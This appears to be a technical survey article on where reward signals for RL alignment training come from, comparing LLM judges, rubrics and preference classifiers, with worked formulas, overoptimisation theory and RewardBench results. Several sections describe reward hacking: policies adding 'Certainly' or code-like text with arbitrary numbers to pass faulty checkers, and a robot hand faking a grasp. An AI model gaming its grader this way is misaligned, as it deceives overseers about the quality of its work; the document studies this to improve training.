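# Judges or preference classifiers: where the reward signal for alignment training should come from

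## How the two kinds of reward signal work

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring what it does and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers of large language models use it late in training, once the model can already predict text and answer questions in the expected format. For some tasks the score is easy to compute, because a program can check whether a sum is right or whether code passes its tests. No such program can judge whether a letter of condolence has the right tone, or whether medical advice leaves out something the patient needs to know, so for tasks like these the score has to come from another model.

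The reward signal usually comes from one of two kinds of model. A *preference classifier* is a model trained on human choices between pairs of answers, and it gives each answer a single number. A *judge* is a general language model, similar to the ones people chat with, that receives the answer along with written instructions for evaluating it. Both are called *graders*, and the model being trained is called the *policy*. The choice of grader matters because training pushes the policy towards whatever the grader scores highly, including answers it scores highly by mistake.

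### From a score to a changed model

In each round of training, the developer takes a prompt from a large collection, and the policy writes several answers to it, with enough randomness that the answers differ. The grader scores each one. An algorithm then slightly adjusts the policy's weights to make the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely, and the next round starts from the updated policy.

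Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the adjustment to the model's weights as a direction multiplied by a number. The direction is the change in the weights that would make a given answer more likely, and the number measures how good that answer was. If the number is negative, the weights move the opposite way. Most set-ups also subtract a penalty that grows as the model being trained moves away from its starting version, which limits how far it can change to raise its score.

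The grader's raw score is a poor choice for that number. An easy prompt may earn 0.9 for nearly every answer and a hard one 0.2, and neither figure shows which answers to encourage. The algorithm needs a baseline to compare with. An older method, proximal policy optimisation, trains an additional model to predict one. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper method, group relative policy optimisation or GRPO, which takes the baseline from the other answers to the same prompt. The result is the group-relative advantage:

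advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose four answers score 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3. The mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.21, so the advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Training makes the top answer more likely and the bottom one less likely, and the middle two have no effect. Every word of an answer gets the same advantage, even if some parts are better than others. Real groups are larger than this. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 answers per question, and *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used 16.

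Under this formula, adding ten points to every score or doubling every score doesn't change the advantages, so a grader only has to get the differences within a group right. But the division also magnifies small differences. Scores of 0.61, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.59 produce exactly the same advantages as the group above, even if the spread is only grader noise. If all the scores are identical, the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. *OR Else* (2026) explains that implementations add a small constant to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero. Lambert describes a variant called Dr. GRPO that leaves out the division. Its drawback is that it gives less weight to hard prompts where only one or two answers in the group succeed, which may be the most instructive ones.

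### Building a preference classifier

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether cooked rice left on the counter overnight is safe to eat. Answer A says to throw the rice away because bacteria may have left a toxin that reheating does not destroy. Answer B also says to throw it away and adds a tip about refrigerating rice promptly, but it says you can tell bad rice by its sour smell, which is not a reliable test.

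A preference classifier is trained on many such pairs, each labeled with the answer a person preferred. Raters often rank more than two answers at once to save effort. For InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from 2022, they ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. Those pairs overlap heavily, and Lambert reports that shuffling them into the data as if they were independent made the classifier overfit. OpenAI's researchers therefore averaged all the pairs from one prompt into a single update.

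Next comes the model. Developers start from an existing language model and attach a small linear layer, usually at the final token of the text, that turns the model's internal representation into one number. The prompt and the answer go in together and the score comes out. Nothing in the data tells the classifier what the score should be, though, since the raters gave only choices. A formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 bridges the gap. It turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a person prefers the first answer:

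P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B)))

Say the classifier gives answer A a score of 1.2 and answer B a score of 0.4. The difference is 0.8, and the formula gives a probability of 0.69 that a rater prefers A. The loss, which training tries to minimise, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the rater's actual choice. If the rater chose A, the loss is −ln 0.69, or 0.37. If the rater chose B, which had a probability of only 0.31, the loss is 1.17. Adjusting the weights to minimise the average loss over all pairs makes the observed choices as probable as possible, a method statisticians call maximum likelihood.

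The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would fit the label as well as 1.2 and 0.4, so a score of 1.2 has no meaning on its own and doesn't show that a response is good. This suits GRPO, which discards the absolute level of the scores. *DeepSeekMath* notes that GRPO's use of relative scores matches the way these graders are trained, which is on comparisons.

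Raters can also record how strongly they prefer a response, such as "much better" or "slightly better", but most developers discard this information. For Llama 2, Meta required a wider gap between scores when the preference was stronger, but it dropped this requirement for Llama 3 after seeing the benefit shrink at larger scale.

### How often raters agree

A classifier can only be as consistent as its labels, and people often disagree about which answer is better. The largest sample here comes from *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), where three experts independently compared each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Two experts agreed on 71.4% of pairs, and all three agreed on 57.8%. Corrected for chance, agreement was 0.43 on a scale where 1 is perfect, ranging from 0.50 for law and regulation to 0.35 for the arts.

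The paper treats 71.4% as a practical upper bound for any model trained on these labels. That seems too low, because a model can learn the majority view, which agrees with individual raters more often than they agree with each other. If every pair without a unanimous verdict split two to one, the majority choice would match about 86% of the individual labels. Noise in the labels still limits a classifier's accuracy, but not to the level of a single expert.

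Some of the disagreement between raters is about whether the two answers differ in quality at all. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), raters compared 120 pairs of answers and could call a tie. Agreement among the five raters the study kept was again moderate, at 0.47, but in 63% of their disagreements one rater had called a tie and the other had picked a winner. When both picked a winner, they agreed well, with a chance-corrected average of 0.68. The standard Bradley-Terry set-up has no label for a tie, so a near-tie enters the data as a win for one answer.

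People also disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated their comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68.0% of 75 cases. They were more consistent when they had first found one answer much better (73.9%) than when they had only slightly preferred it (58.6%). The sample is small, but the pattern fits the evidence on ties.

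The Bradley-Terry formula represents all this disagreement as differences between scores. If 69 of 100 raters prefer answer A, the loss is smallest when A's score is 0.8 higher than the other answer's. The classifier cannot distinguish an answer that is slightly better in a way most raters notice from one that is far better in a way a third of them miss, because both can produce the same gap.

### Building a judge

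A judge needs no training data of its own. The developer writes a prompt that contains the user's question, the answer or answers to evaluate, and instructions. Lambert reprints a well-known prompt from the chat evaluation MT-Bench, which contains two answers and instructions to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and not to favour an answer because of its length or position. The model writes a short explanation, followed by a fixed code for the first answer, the second answer, or a tie. Developers often turn off the randomness in the model's output so that the same answer gets the same verdict.

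A rubric, or written list of criteria, leaves less to the judge's discretion than a general request to assess quality. In *Grad2Reward*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe the usual procedure, in which the judge gets the question, the answer and a single criterion, and outputs True or False. Each criterion has a weight, which the answer earns if the verdict is True. The judge does not have to be a stronger model than the policy. In their experiments, it was a frozen copy of the policy from before training.

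In the version that Gunjal and colleagues used, the reward is the weight of the criteria that the answer meets, divided by the total weight:

reward = sum of (weight × verdict) ÷ sum of weights, where a verdict is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if not

Each of their questions had its own rubric of 7 to 20 criteria. OpenAI's models o3-mini and GPT-4o wrote most of the rubrics from reference answers, and sorted the criteria into essential (weight 1.0), important (0.7), optional (0.3) and pitfalls to avoid (0.9).

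With those weights, a rubric for the rice question might look like this. The verdicts for A and B are based on the answers described above. Answer C is new. It explains the toxin, gives the storage tip and warns that smell doesn't show whether the rice is safe, but never says whether to eat it.

| Criterion | Weight | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the person not to eat the rice | 1.0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
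| Explains that reheating does not destroy the toxin | 0.7 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Says how to store rice next time | 0.3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Avoids presenting smell as a reliable test | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Reward** | | **0.90** | **0.45** | **0.66** |

The rubric ranks A above B, as the classifier did. If A and B were the only answers in the group, the two graders would have the same effect on the policy, because the advantages in a group of two are always +1 and −1, whatever the gap between the scores. With C in the group, the size of the gaps matters. The rubric scores give advantages of +1.25 for A, −1.19 for B and −0.06 for C. Training would push the policy strongly away from B, which told the person to throw the rice out, and leave the evasive C about as likely as before. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) uses the term "compensation" for this problem, in which an answer that misses a critical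 criterion can make up the lost reward by meeting easier ones. The problem comes entirely from adding up the verdicts in the table, all of which are correct.

Some papers combine the verdicts differently. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* gives pitfalls a negative weight, divides by the positive weights alone, and limits the result to between 0 and 1. With the same verdicts, A scores 0.85, B 0.20 and C 0.50. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also starts from negative weights but credits an answer for each pitfall it avoids, which brings the scores back to 0.90, 0.45 and 0.66.

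Some judges give each criterion a graded score instead of a yes or no. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) shows why equal weights don't guarantee equal influence in this case. For example, a judge might give 0.9 when an answer meets one criterion and 0.1 when it doesn't, but 0.6 and 0.4 for another. The first criterion then moves the total four times as much as the second, even though they have the same weight in the rubric.

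Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single rating from 1 to 10. This avoids choosing numerical weights by hand, but nobody can see how the judge weights the criteria.

### Generative reward models

Developers can also train a language model on human preference labels and still have it write its verdict as text. This is called a *generative reward model*, though the literature often uses the name for untrained judges too. In *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) count the prompted judge as the most common generative reward model. The two are worth distinguishing because only the trained model has learned from a dedicated set of human choices.

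In *RRC*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe the simplest way to train a judge. The model is given the question and both answers, and predicts the letter of the answer that people preferred. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct letter. If the model gives the correct letter, "A", a probability of 0.69 for the rice question, its loss is 0.37, the same as the preference classifier's. The two models compute the probability differently, and only the judge can write out reasoning first.

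Turning a judge's verdict into a numerical reward for reinforcement learning takes more work. A common method has the judge compare each new answer with a reference answer from the policy, and uses the probability it gives to the letter "A" as the reward. According to Wang and colleagues, this fails when the judge reasons first, because the probability is usually close to 0 or 1 by the time it finishes reasoning, so the reward no longer shows how much better an answer is. Their method has the judge compare the answers in a group with one another and rewards each answer in proportion to its wins. Comparing every pair of 16 answers takes 120 calls to the judge, while a preference classifier needs 16. The verdicts can also be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, so the method needs a rule for resolving them.

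The written reasoning can be flawed even when the verdict is correct. Developers now often train generative reward models by reinforcement learning too, with a reward of 1 whenever the verdict matches the human label. A random guess earns that reward half the time. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared several models' critiques with human critiques of the same pairs and found that 20 to 30% of correct verdicts came with a flawed critique, with higher rates for some models. The true rate may be lower, because another language model made the comparison and a critique can differ from a human one without being wrong.

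### From human comparisons to written principles

Learning a reward from people predates chatbots. An early system called TAMER had people score an agent's actions one by one and fitted a reward model to their scores. Today's preference classifiers descend directly from *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), by Paul Christiano and colleagues. People watched pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour, in Atari games for instance, and chose the better clip. A model learned to predict those choices, and the agent trained against the model's predictions, so people didn't have to watch everything the agent did.

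Researchers applied the method to language models in 2019, then used it to train them to summarize text and follow instructions. OpenAI described InstructGPT in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), and said later that year that it had trained ChatGPT with the same methods, apart from slight differences in data collection.

Human comparisons are expensive, so developers looked for a substitute. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in December 2022, a language model compared pairs of answers using a short list of written principles, and its choices replaced human labels on questions of harm. Anthropic then trained a preference classifier on those choices and used the classifier's scores as the reward for training the policy. Prompted judges became popular in 2023 for evaluating chatbots, and developers soon used their verdicts to create preference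 data as well. In the last two years or so, researchers including Gunjal and colleagues have used a judge's rubric scores directly as the reward in reinforcement learning.

### Two questions behind one contrast

Constitutional AI is hard to categorize as either a judge or a classifier method because it used a judge to train a preference classifier. Separating the source of the standard from the form of the output removes this difficulty. The standard can come from human choices, or from written instructions together with a model's general knowledge. The output can be only a number, or reasoned text that ends in a verdict.

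| | Bare number | Reasoned text, then a verdict |
|---|---|---|
| **Standard from human choices** | Preference classifier | Generative reward model |
| **Standard from written instructions and general knowledge** | Classifier fitted to a model's verdicts, as in Constitutional AI; judge that gives a rating without reasoning | Judge with a rubric |

Most arguments for judges compare the bottom right of this table with the top left. Those two cells differ in two ways, so if the judge does better, the cause could be the instructions or the reasoning. Wang, Zhu and colleagues kept the source of the standard fixed by training a classifier and a generative reward model from the same small model on the same labelled pairs. The generative model was better at ranking answers, but most of its lead disappeared when the scores were used as the reward in training.

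The rows also overlap. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* trained a model on expert choices to write rubrics, so its standard is a text that anyone can read but is also derived from human comparisons. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) note in *REWARDBENCH 2* that the labels for classifiers may come from known correct answers or the judgements of other language models, as well as from people.

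More important, a judge has usually been trained on human preferences before anyone prompts it to judge. Lambert lists Claude, Llama 2, Llama 3, Nemotron and Tülu 3 among the models whose developers trained them with human feedback or closely related methods. When such a model rates one answer as clearer than another, its rating partly reflects the preferences of raters like the ones who disagreed about three pairs in ten. The classifier, in turn, starts as a language model and keeps much of what that model learned. Malik and colleagues found that classifiers built on different starting models had different strengths, even when those models belonged to the same family.

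So judges and classifiers differ in degree. The same language model could become a classifier if a developer refits it to new comparisons, or a judge if the developer writes it a prompt. The two graders do differ sharply in how the developer changes the standard afterwards. A developer using a judge can edit a sentence in the rubric and rerun the judge the same afternoon, while one using a classifier has to collect or relabel comparisons, refit the model, and then test whether the change worked.

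## What theory predicts about training against an imperfect grader

The harm from a grader's mistakes depends on how hard the policy is trained against the grader and on which answers the grader gets wrong. Researchers first studied this with classifiers, the usual graders at the time, and much of what they found also applies to judges.

### The overoptimisation curves

A policy's score can rise because its answers improve or because it exploits the grader's errors. Telling these apart requires a second, more trusted measure of quality, and collecting enough human ratings is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter preference classifier, treating its scores as the truth. This *gold grader* labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one it scored higher. Gao and colleagues trained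 smaller classifiers on those labels, optimised policies against them, and used the gold grader to measure how much the policies' answers had actually improved.

They plotted that gain against the policy's distance from its starting version. The usual measure is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL, which is zero for an unchanged policy and grows as its probabilities for different answers shift. With d as the square root of KL, two formulas fitted the results:

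best-of-N: gain = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d × (α − β × log d)

In both curves, α sets the early return and β sets how quickly it shrinks. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at d = α/β, where the chosen answers are no better than unselected ones. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, the peak would come at about 1,400 sampled answers. The reinforcement learning curve peaks later, at d = exp(α/β − 1). The classifier's score shows no such peak, so a developer watching only that score wouldn't know when to stop.

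Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for samples of up to 60,000.

Gao and colleagues attribute the two constants mainly to different faults, the first to noise and the second to extrapolation. If a score is true quality plus an independent random error, the top-scoring answers are partly good and partly lucky. When quality and error are normally distributed with equal variance, only half of the apparent gain is real. True quality would still keep rising, just more slowly than the score, so this kind of noise can't explain a fall. The fall comes from extrapolation. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the classifier learns to reward length, and the policy then writes answers longer than any the raters saw.

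A fitted classifier therefore supports only a limited amount of training. Larger classifiers had a smaller β. More comparisons also helped, but classifiers trained on fewer than about 2,000 barely beat chance. A penalty on distance from the starting policy worked like stopping early and didn't improve the gold score attainable at a given distance. Training without a separate classifier doesn't remove the problem either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train the policy directly on preference pairs.

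Gao and colleagues had no clean formula for the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply an upper limit:

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here σ is the spread in true quality between answers, K is the KL the developer allows, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further training can't raise the limit, and more data raises it very slowly. If p is 0.01, increasing the number of comparisons from 100,000 to 10 million raises the limit by 27%. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold grader and up to 300,000 comparisons, a curve of this shape explained 97 to 99% of the variation in results.

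### The same curves for judges

Noise and extrapolation can affect any grader, however the developer built it. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, derive a formula for small distances that covers anything that outputs a number. In the notation above, it is:

gain ≈ A × d + B × d²

This has the same shape as the best-of-N curve. A depends on the correlation between the grader's scores and human ratings. B depends mostly on how good the answers are at the extremes of the grader's scale, so two graders can correlate equally well with people and still lead to different results once training favours their top-scored answers. Choi and colleagues tested this with graders including GPT-4o as a judge of summaries. They estimated A and B from 30% of the human-rated items and predicted the gains on the rest more accurately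 than with A alone. The test covered only very gentle optimisation, with KL up to 0.10, whereas picking the better of two answers gives a KL of 0.19.

Where a grader's errors lie also determines whether quality rises before it falls. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a toy example with five possible outputs and two graders whose largest error is the same size. One grader overrates two poor outputs that the starting policy rarely produces. Optimising against this grader first raises true reward from 0.31 to 0.67, then lowers it to 0.40. The other grader overrates a poor output that is already common, and true reward falls from the start.

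Training against judges has produced both patterns. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), accuracy rose and then fell. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026), accuracy stayed flat or fell as the judges accepted more and more answers.

### An accurate grader can teach slowly

Developers usually compare graders by accuracy, the share of answer pairs they put in the right order. But a grader that scores four answers 0.503, 0.502, 0.501 and 0.500 can rank them perfectly and still provide only a weak training signal. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this as a theorem. Its key quantity is *reward variance*, the spread of a grader's scores over the answers the policy is likely to write. It equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two such answers.

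The time needed to reach a given improvement is provably at least proportional to the variance of the grader's scores across the model's likely answers, raised to the power −1/3. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, the minimum time is ten times longer. When likely answers score almost the same, the objective is flat, so making one answer more probable than another barely changes the average reward. Accuracy depends only on how the grader orders answers, so training against a perfectly accurate grader can be arbitrarily slow, and training against a very inaccurate one can be fast if it gives a much higher score to one good answer.

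Razin and colleagues then tested this on a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. One grader was the gold grader with its scores squeezed together, so it ranked every pair correctly but had a variance of only 0.111. Another, an ordinary classifier trained on the policy's own answers, ranked only 66% of such pairs correctly but had a variance of 0.630. Training against the squeezed grader raised the gold score significantly more slowly than training against the less accurate ones. Across all the graders, the gain after one epoch had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation with the gain, at 0.94.

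The result is about how fast the policy improves over a few epochs. With longer training, improvement levelled off sooner with the inaccurate classifiers, and some can make the policy worse. The result doesn't apply to best-of-N, where only the grader's ranking of the responses matters and a perfectly accurate grader is always the best choice.

GRPO divides by the spread of rewards in each group, which cancels any uniform shrinking of the differences between them. But if every answer in a group gets the same reward, the policy learns nothing from that group. This is a practical problem for judges that answer yes or no. If a judge accepts 95% of a policy's answers and the verdicts are independent, all the answers in a group of 16 will pass 44% of the time. Classifiers rarely produce exact ties. Kenton and colleagues sampled their judge eight times per answer and averaged the votes, which gives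 nine possible scores instead of two.

Reward variance also depends on the policy. A grader that separates one model's answers well may give another model's answers nearly equal scores, so no ranking of graders holds for every policy. Generative reward models, like classifiers, can be more accurate and still train worse policies. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compared models that reason before giving a verdict with models that give it directly. The reasoning models were more accurate on fixed pairs, but in seven of eight matched set-ups the direct models trained policies that reached a higher peak score from the gold grader.

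### Two graders with the same accuracy

Accuracy also does not distinguish between the kinds of mistakes a grader makes. Suppose a policy writes 100 answers, 70 right and 30 wrong, and two graders each judge 90 of the 100 correctly.

| | Strict grader | Lenient grader |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers rejected | 8 of 70 | 1 of 70 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 2 of 30 | 9 of 30 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
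| Answers rewarded | 64 | 78 |
| Share of rewarded answers that are wrong | 3.1% | 11.5% |

The lenient grader rewards wrong answers at almost four times the other grader's rate. Whether this makes it worse for training depends on whether its mistakes follow a pattern.

If the graders' errors are random, the lenient grader may not be worse at all. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) models GRPO with a grader that errs at random. The direction of learning depends on J, the share of right answers accepted minus the share of wrong answers accepted. J is 0.82 for the strict grader and 0.69 for the lenient one. Because both are positive, the model predicts that the policy ends up giving only right answers with either grader. The speed depends on J divided by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is nearly the same for the strict grader (1.71) and the lenient one (1.66). Once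 95% of the answers are right, the figures are 2.26 and 3.19, and the policy learns faster with the lenient grader because most of the noise by then comes from rejecting good answers.

Experiments don't fully support this. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that in Rad and colleagues' own coding experiments with J held at 0.3, wrongly accepting answers lowered the final score slightly more than wrongly rejecting them (to 14.6 and 16.0 respectively, against 20.8 with clean rewards). *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), however, cautions that its coding experiments don't show false positives to be inherently more harmful than false negatives.

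Grading errors that follow a pattern are far more dangerous than random ones, because the policy can learn the pattern. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) trained models on decimal arithmetic with a perfect checker and then added faults to it. Random errors only delayed learning, and so did wrongly rejecting answers in a particular format, since the policy could switch to another format. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the policy added the word, mostly kept its reasoning sound, and stopped improving too early. When the word was "python", the policy began to write code-like text followed by an arbitrary number.

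According to Gupta and Joshi, training against the clean checker produced 85.6% correct answers, compared with 64.3% for the checker with the "Certainly" fault and 0.6% for the one with the "python" fault. The overall error rate at the start of training didn't predict these outcomes. A fault that few early answers trigger can still ruin training if the policy learns to trigger it.

The lenient grader's nine mistakes could be almost harmless if they are scattered, or disastrous if all nine answers cite a source that doesn't exist. The strict grader's two mistakes could be worse if they are easy to reproduce. A developer choosing between graders therefore needs to know where the errors are as well as how many there are.

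### Is checking easier than producing?

The main theoretical argument for judges is that a model can often recognise a good answer that it would struggle to write. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of a sudoku, which takes a long time to solve but moments to check. *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* calls this "a very general principle that holds across many domains". If that's right, a judge no stronger than the policy can still help improve it, and a judge that improves with each new model could keep up with stronger policies. A preference classifier also benefits from checking being easier than writing, since raters only compare answers, but people can't read every answer the policy writes in training.

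There is some evidence from mathematics that models check work better than they produce it. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had three models check their own solutions to hard problems step by step. Each model's share of correctly judged steps was consistently higher than its share of correctly written ones. But a model that approved every step would score the same on both, so the result shows only that the models did better than they would have by approving everything.

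Checking a sudoku requires only the rules, but checking a factual answer requires knowledge, and a model that never learned a fact may be no better at recognising it than at recalling it. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites a study that found no advantage for checking answers over producing them on one set of factual questions, though it suggests that this may reflect how well the training data covered those facts. It also cites a proposal that repeated self-improvement narrows the gap between a model's ability to check answers and its ability to produce them, which would use up the advantage that makes a judge helpful.

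Training also makes the grader's job harder. A model has to succeed only once to write a good answer, but a grader has to reject every bad answer the model can find, and training in effect searches for the ones that get through. Gupta and Joshi cite a grader without reference answers that caught 68% of wrong answers from weak models but only 17% from stronger ones. So even if ordinary answers are easier to check than to write, answers that training has selected for getting past the grader may not be.

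The second argument for judges is that written principles apply to cases no rater has seen. If a rubric written for questions about cooked rice penalises presenting unreliable tests as reliable, it applies just as well to questions about wild mushrooms. Kenton and colleagues suggest that this generality could allow training on many more kinds of task without designing a reward for each. A classifier has to infer the principle from examples, and Liu and colleagues report that classifiers in particular struggle when questions or reasoning formats differ from their training data.

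But the judge needs relevant knowledge to apply the principle correctly. If it lacks the information that a given mushroom test is unreliable, it will approve the answer even though the rule is good. Written principles replace the need for enough examples with the need for a judge that has the right knowledge, which is worthwhile on subjects where the judge's knowledge is strong.

### How far human choices anchor the signal

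The case for independence is stronger for classifiers than for judges, because people supply their labels and can catch an error that the policy and a similar judge share. Suppose 12 of 16 answers to the rice question recommend the smell test. If the judge also treats smell as reliable and rewards only those 12, they get an advantage of +0.58 and the four correct answers get −1.73. Training then removes the correct answers. A classifier trained on the choices of well-informed raters would give the four correct answers +1.73 and the rest −0.58.

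The risk is greatest when the policy and the judge are the same model. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) describes how DeepSeek-V4's policy grades its own outputs using rubrics. Using a different model as the judge helps only to the extent that its errors differ from the policy's. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading judges together provided about as much information as two independent votes.

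Aouad and colleagues' limit gives the anchoring argument some formal support. With no comparisons, M and the possible gain are both zero. But the theorem assumes that the starting policy contains no information about quality and that comparisons are the only source of it. A real judge has been trained on a great deal of text about food safety, and may apply that knowledge more reliably when reading an answer than when writing one. The theorem rules out improvement from a grader that adds no information, but a judge adds some whenever checking an answer is easier than writing one.

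The classifier also learns the errors in human labels. If 60% of raters think the smell test is sound advice, the Bradley-Terry loss is smallest when the classifier scores the wrong answer 0.41 higher than the right one. More labels from the same raters would make that estimate more precise without correcting the error. Random disagreement does less damage. In Aouad and colleagues' analysis, noisy labels leave the upper limit unchanged, though they may reduce the gain a developer can count on.

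Gao and colleagues say their experiments miss this source of error because their labels matched the gold grader exactly. They cite a robot hand trained on human feedback that learned only to look as if it were grasping a ball. People had chosen what looked right to them, so a classifier could have predicted their choices perfectly and still rewarded the fake grasp.

The labels also tie the classifier to human judgment only on the answers people labelled. On other answers, it relies on patterns in those labels and on what its underlying language model had already learned. In Razin and colleagues' main experiments, that model was the starting policy itself, so such a classifier may share some of the policy's blind spots on answers the labels don't cover.

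The standard remedy is to collect new comparisons on the policy's latest answers and retrain the classifier. Gao and colleagues calculate that covering the same distance in k rounds, with fresh labels each time, would add β × d × log k to the gain if the constants stay the same from round to round. This offsets the losses from extrapolation but leaves α unchanged. It wouldn't correct a mistake that the raters make in every round.

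## Benchmark comparisons of judges and classifiers

Most direct comparisons of judges and classifiers come from benchmarks, because the surest test of a grader, training a policy against it, is slow. For RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues ran training experiments that each took two days on 16 GPUs, while scoring a typical 8-billion-parameter grader on their benchmark took about eight minutes.

A reward-model benchmark is a fixed list of prompts, each with two or more answers and a label for the best one. A grader's benchmark score is the share of prompts where it ranks the labelled answer first. This is accuracy in the sense of the previous section, measured on answers that other models wrote before the test. The benchmark doesn't measure how widely the grader spreads its scores, or how it handles answers that training has selected for exploiting its errors.

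### From RewardBench to RewardBench 2

Researchers used to test graders on comparisons held out from earlier training data. According to *RewardBench* (2024), accuracy on those sets could reach only 60 to 70%, because the annotators disagreed with one another. RewardBench, from the Allen Institute for AI, instead used many pairs in which one answer is worse for a reason people can verify, such as a bug or a false statement. Its 2,985 prompts cover chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning. A grader is correct when it scores the better answer higher, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

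In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) list older classifiers that score up to 95.1% on RewardBench, compared with 86.7% for GPT-4o and 84.2% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judges. But they found that raising a classifier's RewardBench score from about 80% to above 90% didn't reliably improve its scores on newer benchmarks. Of the top 20 models, 16 shared a base model or had very similar training data.

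Some of that data overlapped with the test. In *MagPie RewardBench Contamination*, Lambert searched a popular Skywork AI training set for runs of at least seven words that also occur in RewardBench prompts. The search found 673 matches, 233 of them in a mathematics subset of 447 prompts. The overlap looks accidental, because a language model had generated the matching training prompts, and Lambert thinks that model had probably seen some of the test prompts in its own training.

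Malik and colleagues, also mostly at Ai2, published RewardBench 2 in June 2025. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts are previously unreleased requests from real users. In five of its six domains, each prompt has one good answer and three bad ones, so random guessing scores about 25%. Leading graders scored about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench. The developers determined the right answer differently in each domain. The overall score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores.

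For factuality, models answered some prompts normally and were told to make subtle mistakes on others. GPT-4o marked each answer as accurate or inaccurate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then picked the most accurate of the four answers, and the team threw out the roughly 30% of items where the two models disagreed. For precise instructions, each prompt has a constraint such as "Answer without the letter u", and a program checks whether the answer obeys it. All four answers come from the same model, so they should be of similar general quality. For mathematics, the team used the most common result among many sampled answers as the reference and checked every item by hand.

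For safety, GPT-4o used written rubrics to decide whether an answer declined a request as it should, and the team checked half the items. For focus, a language model altered the prompt slightly, and answers to the altered prompt served as the bad answers to the original. The team checked this method but not every item. The last domain, ties, has questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A grader does well if it scores every right answer above every wrong one and the gap in scores between right and wrong answers is larger than the gaps among the right answers.

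### Which kind led in June 2025

Malik and colleagues used one prompt to have each judge pick the best of the four answers and another to have it rate each answer separately from 1 to 10. They reported the result from whichever prompt worked better. The two highest scorers were a judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and a classifier, QRM-Gemma-2-27B.

| Domain | Prompts | Gemini 2.5 Flash (judge) | QRM-Gemma-2-27B (classifier) |
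|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | 65.7 | 78.5 |
| Precise instructions | 160 | 55.3 | 37.2 |
| Mathematics | 183 | 81.1 | 69.9 |
| Safety | 450 | 90.9 | 95.8 |
| Focus | 495 | 86.7 | 95.4 |
| Ties | 102 | 83.4 | 83.2 |
| **Average** | | **77.2** | **76.7** |

The half-point gap in the averages is too small to be meaningful, because some domains are so small that chance alone can move an average by about two points either way. The gaps within domains are more informative, though they hold only partly for judges and classifiers as groups. The published table covers eight judges and 17 classifiers. Three judges beat the best classifier's score of 45.0 on precise instructions, but the other five scored 41.9 or less. Four judges beat the best classifier's 70.5 in mathematics. On safety, ten classifiers beat the best judge. Neither kind has a clear lead on factuality. The two highest scores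 came from judges, GPT-4.1 (82.9) and Claude Opus 4 (82.7), but another judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did much worse than the better classifiers.

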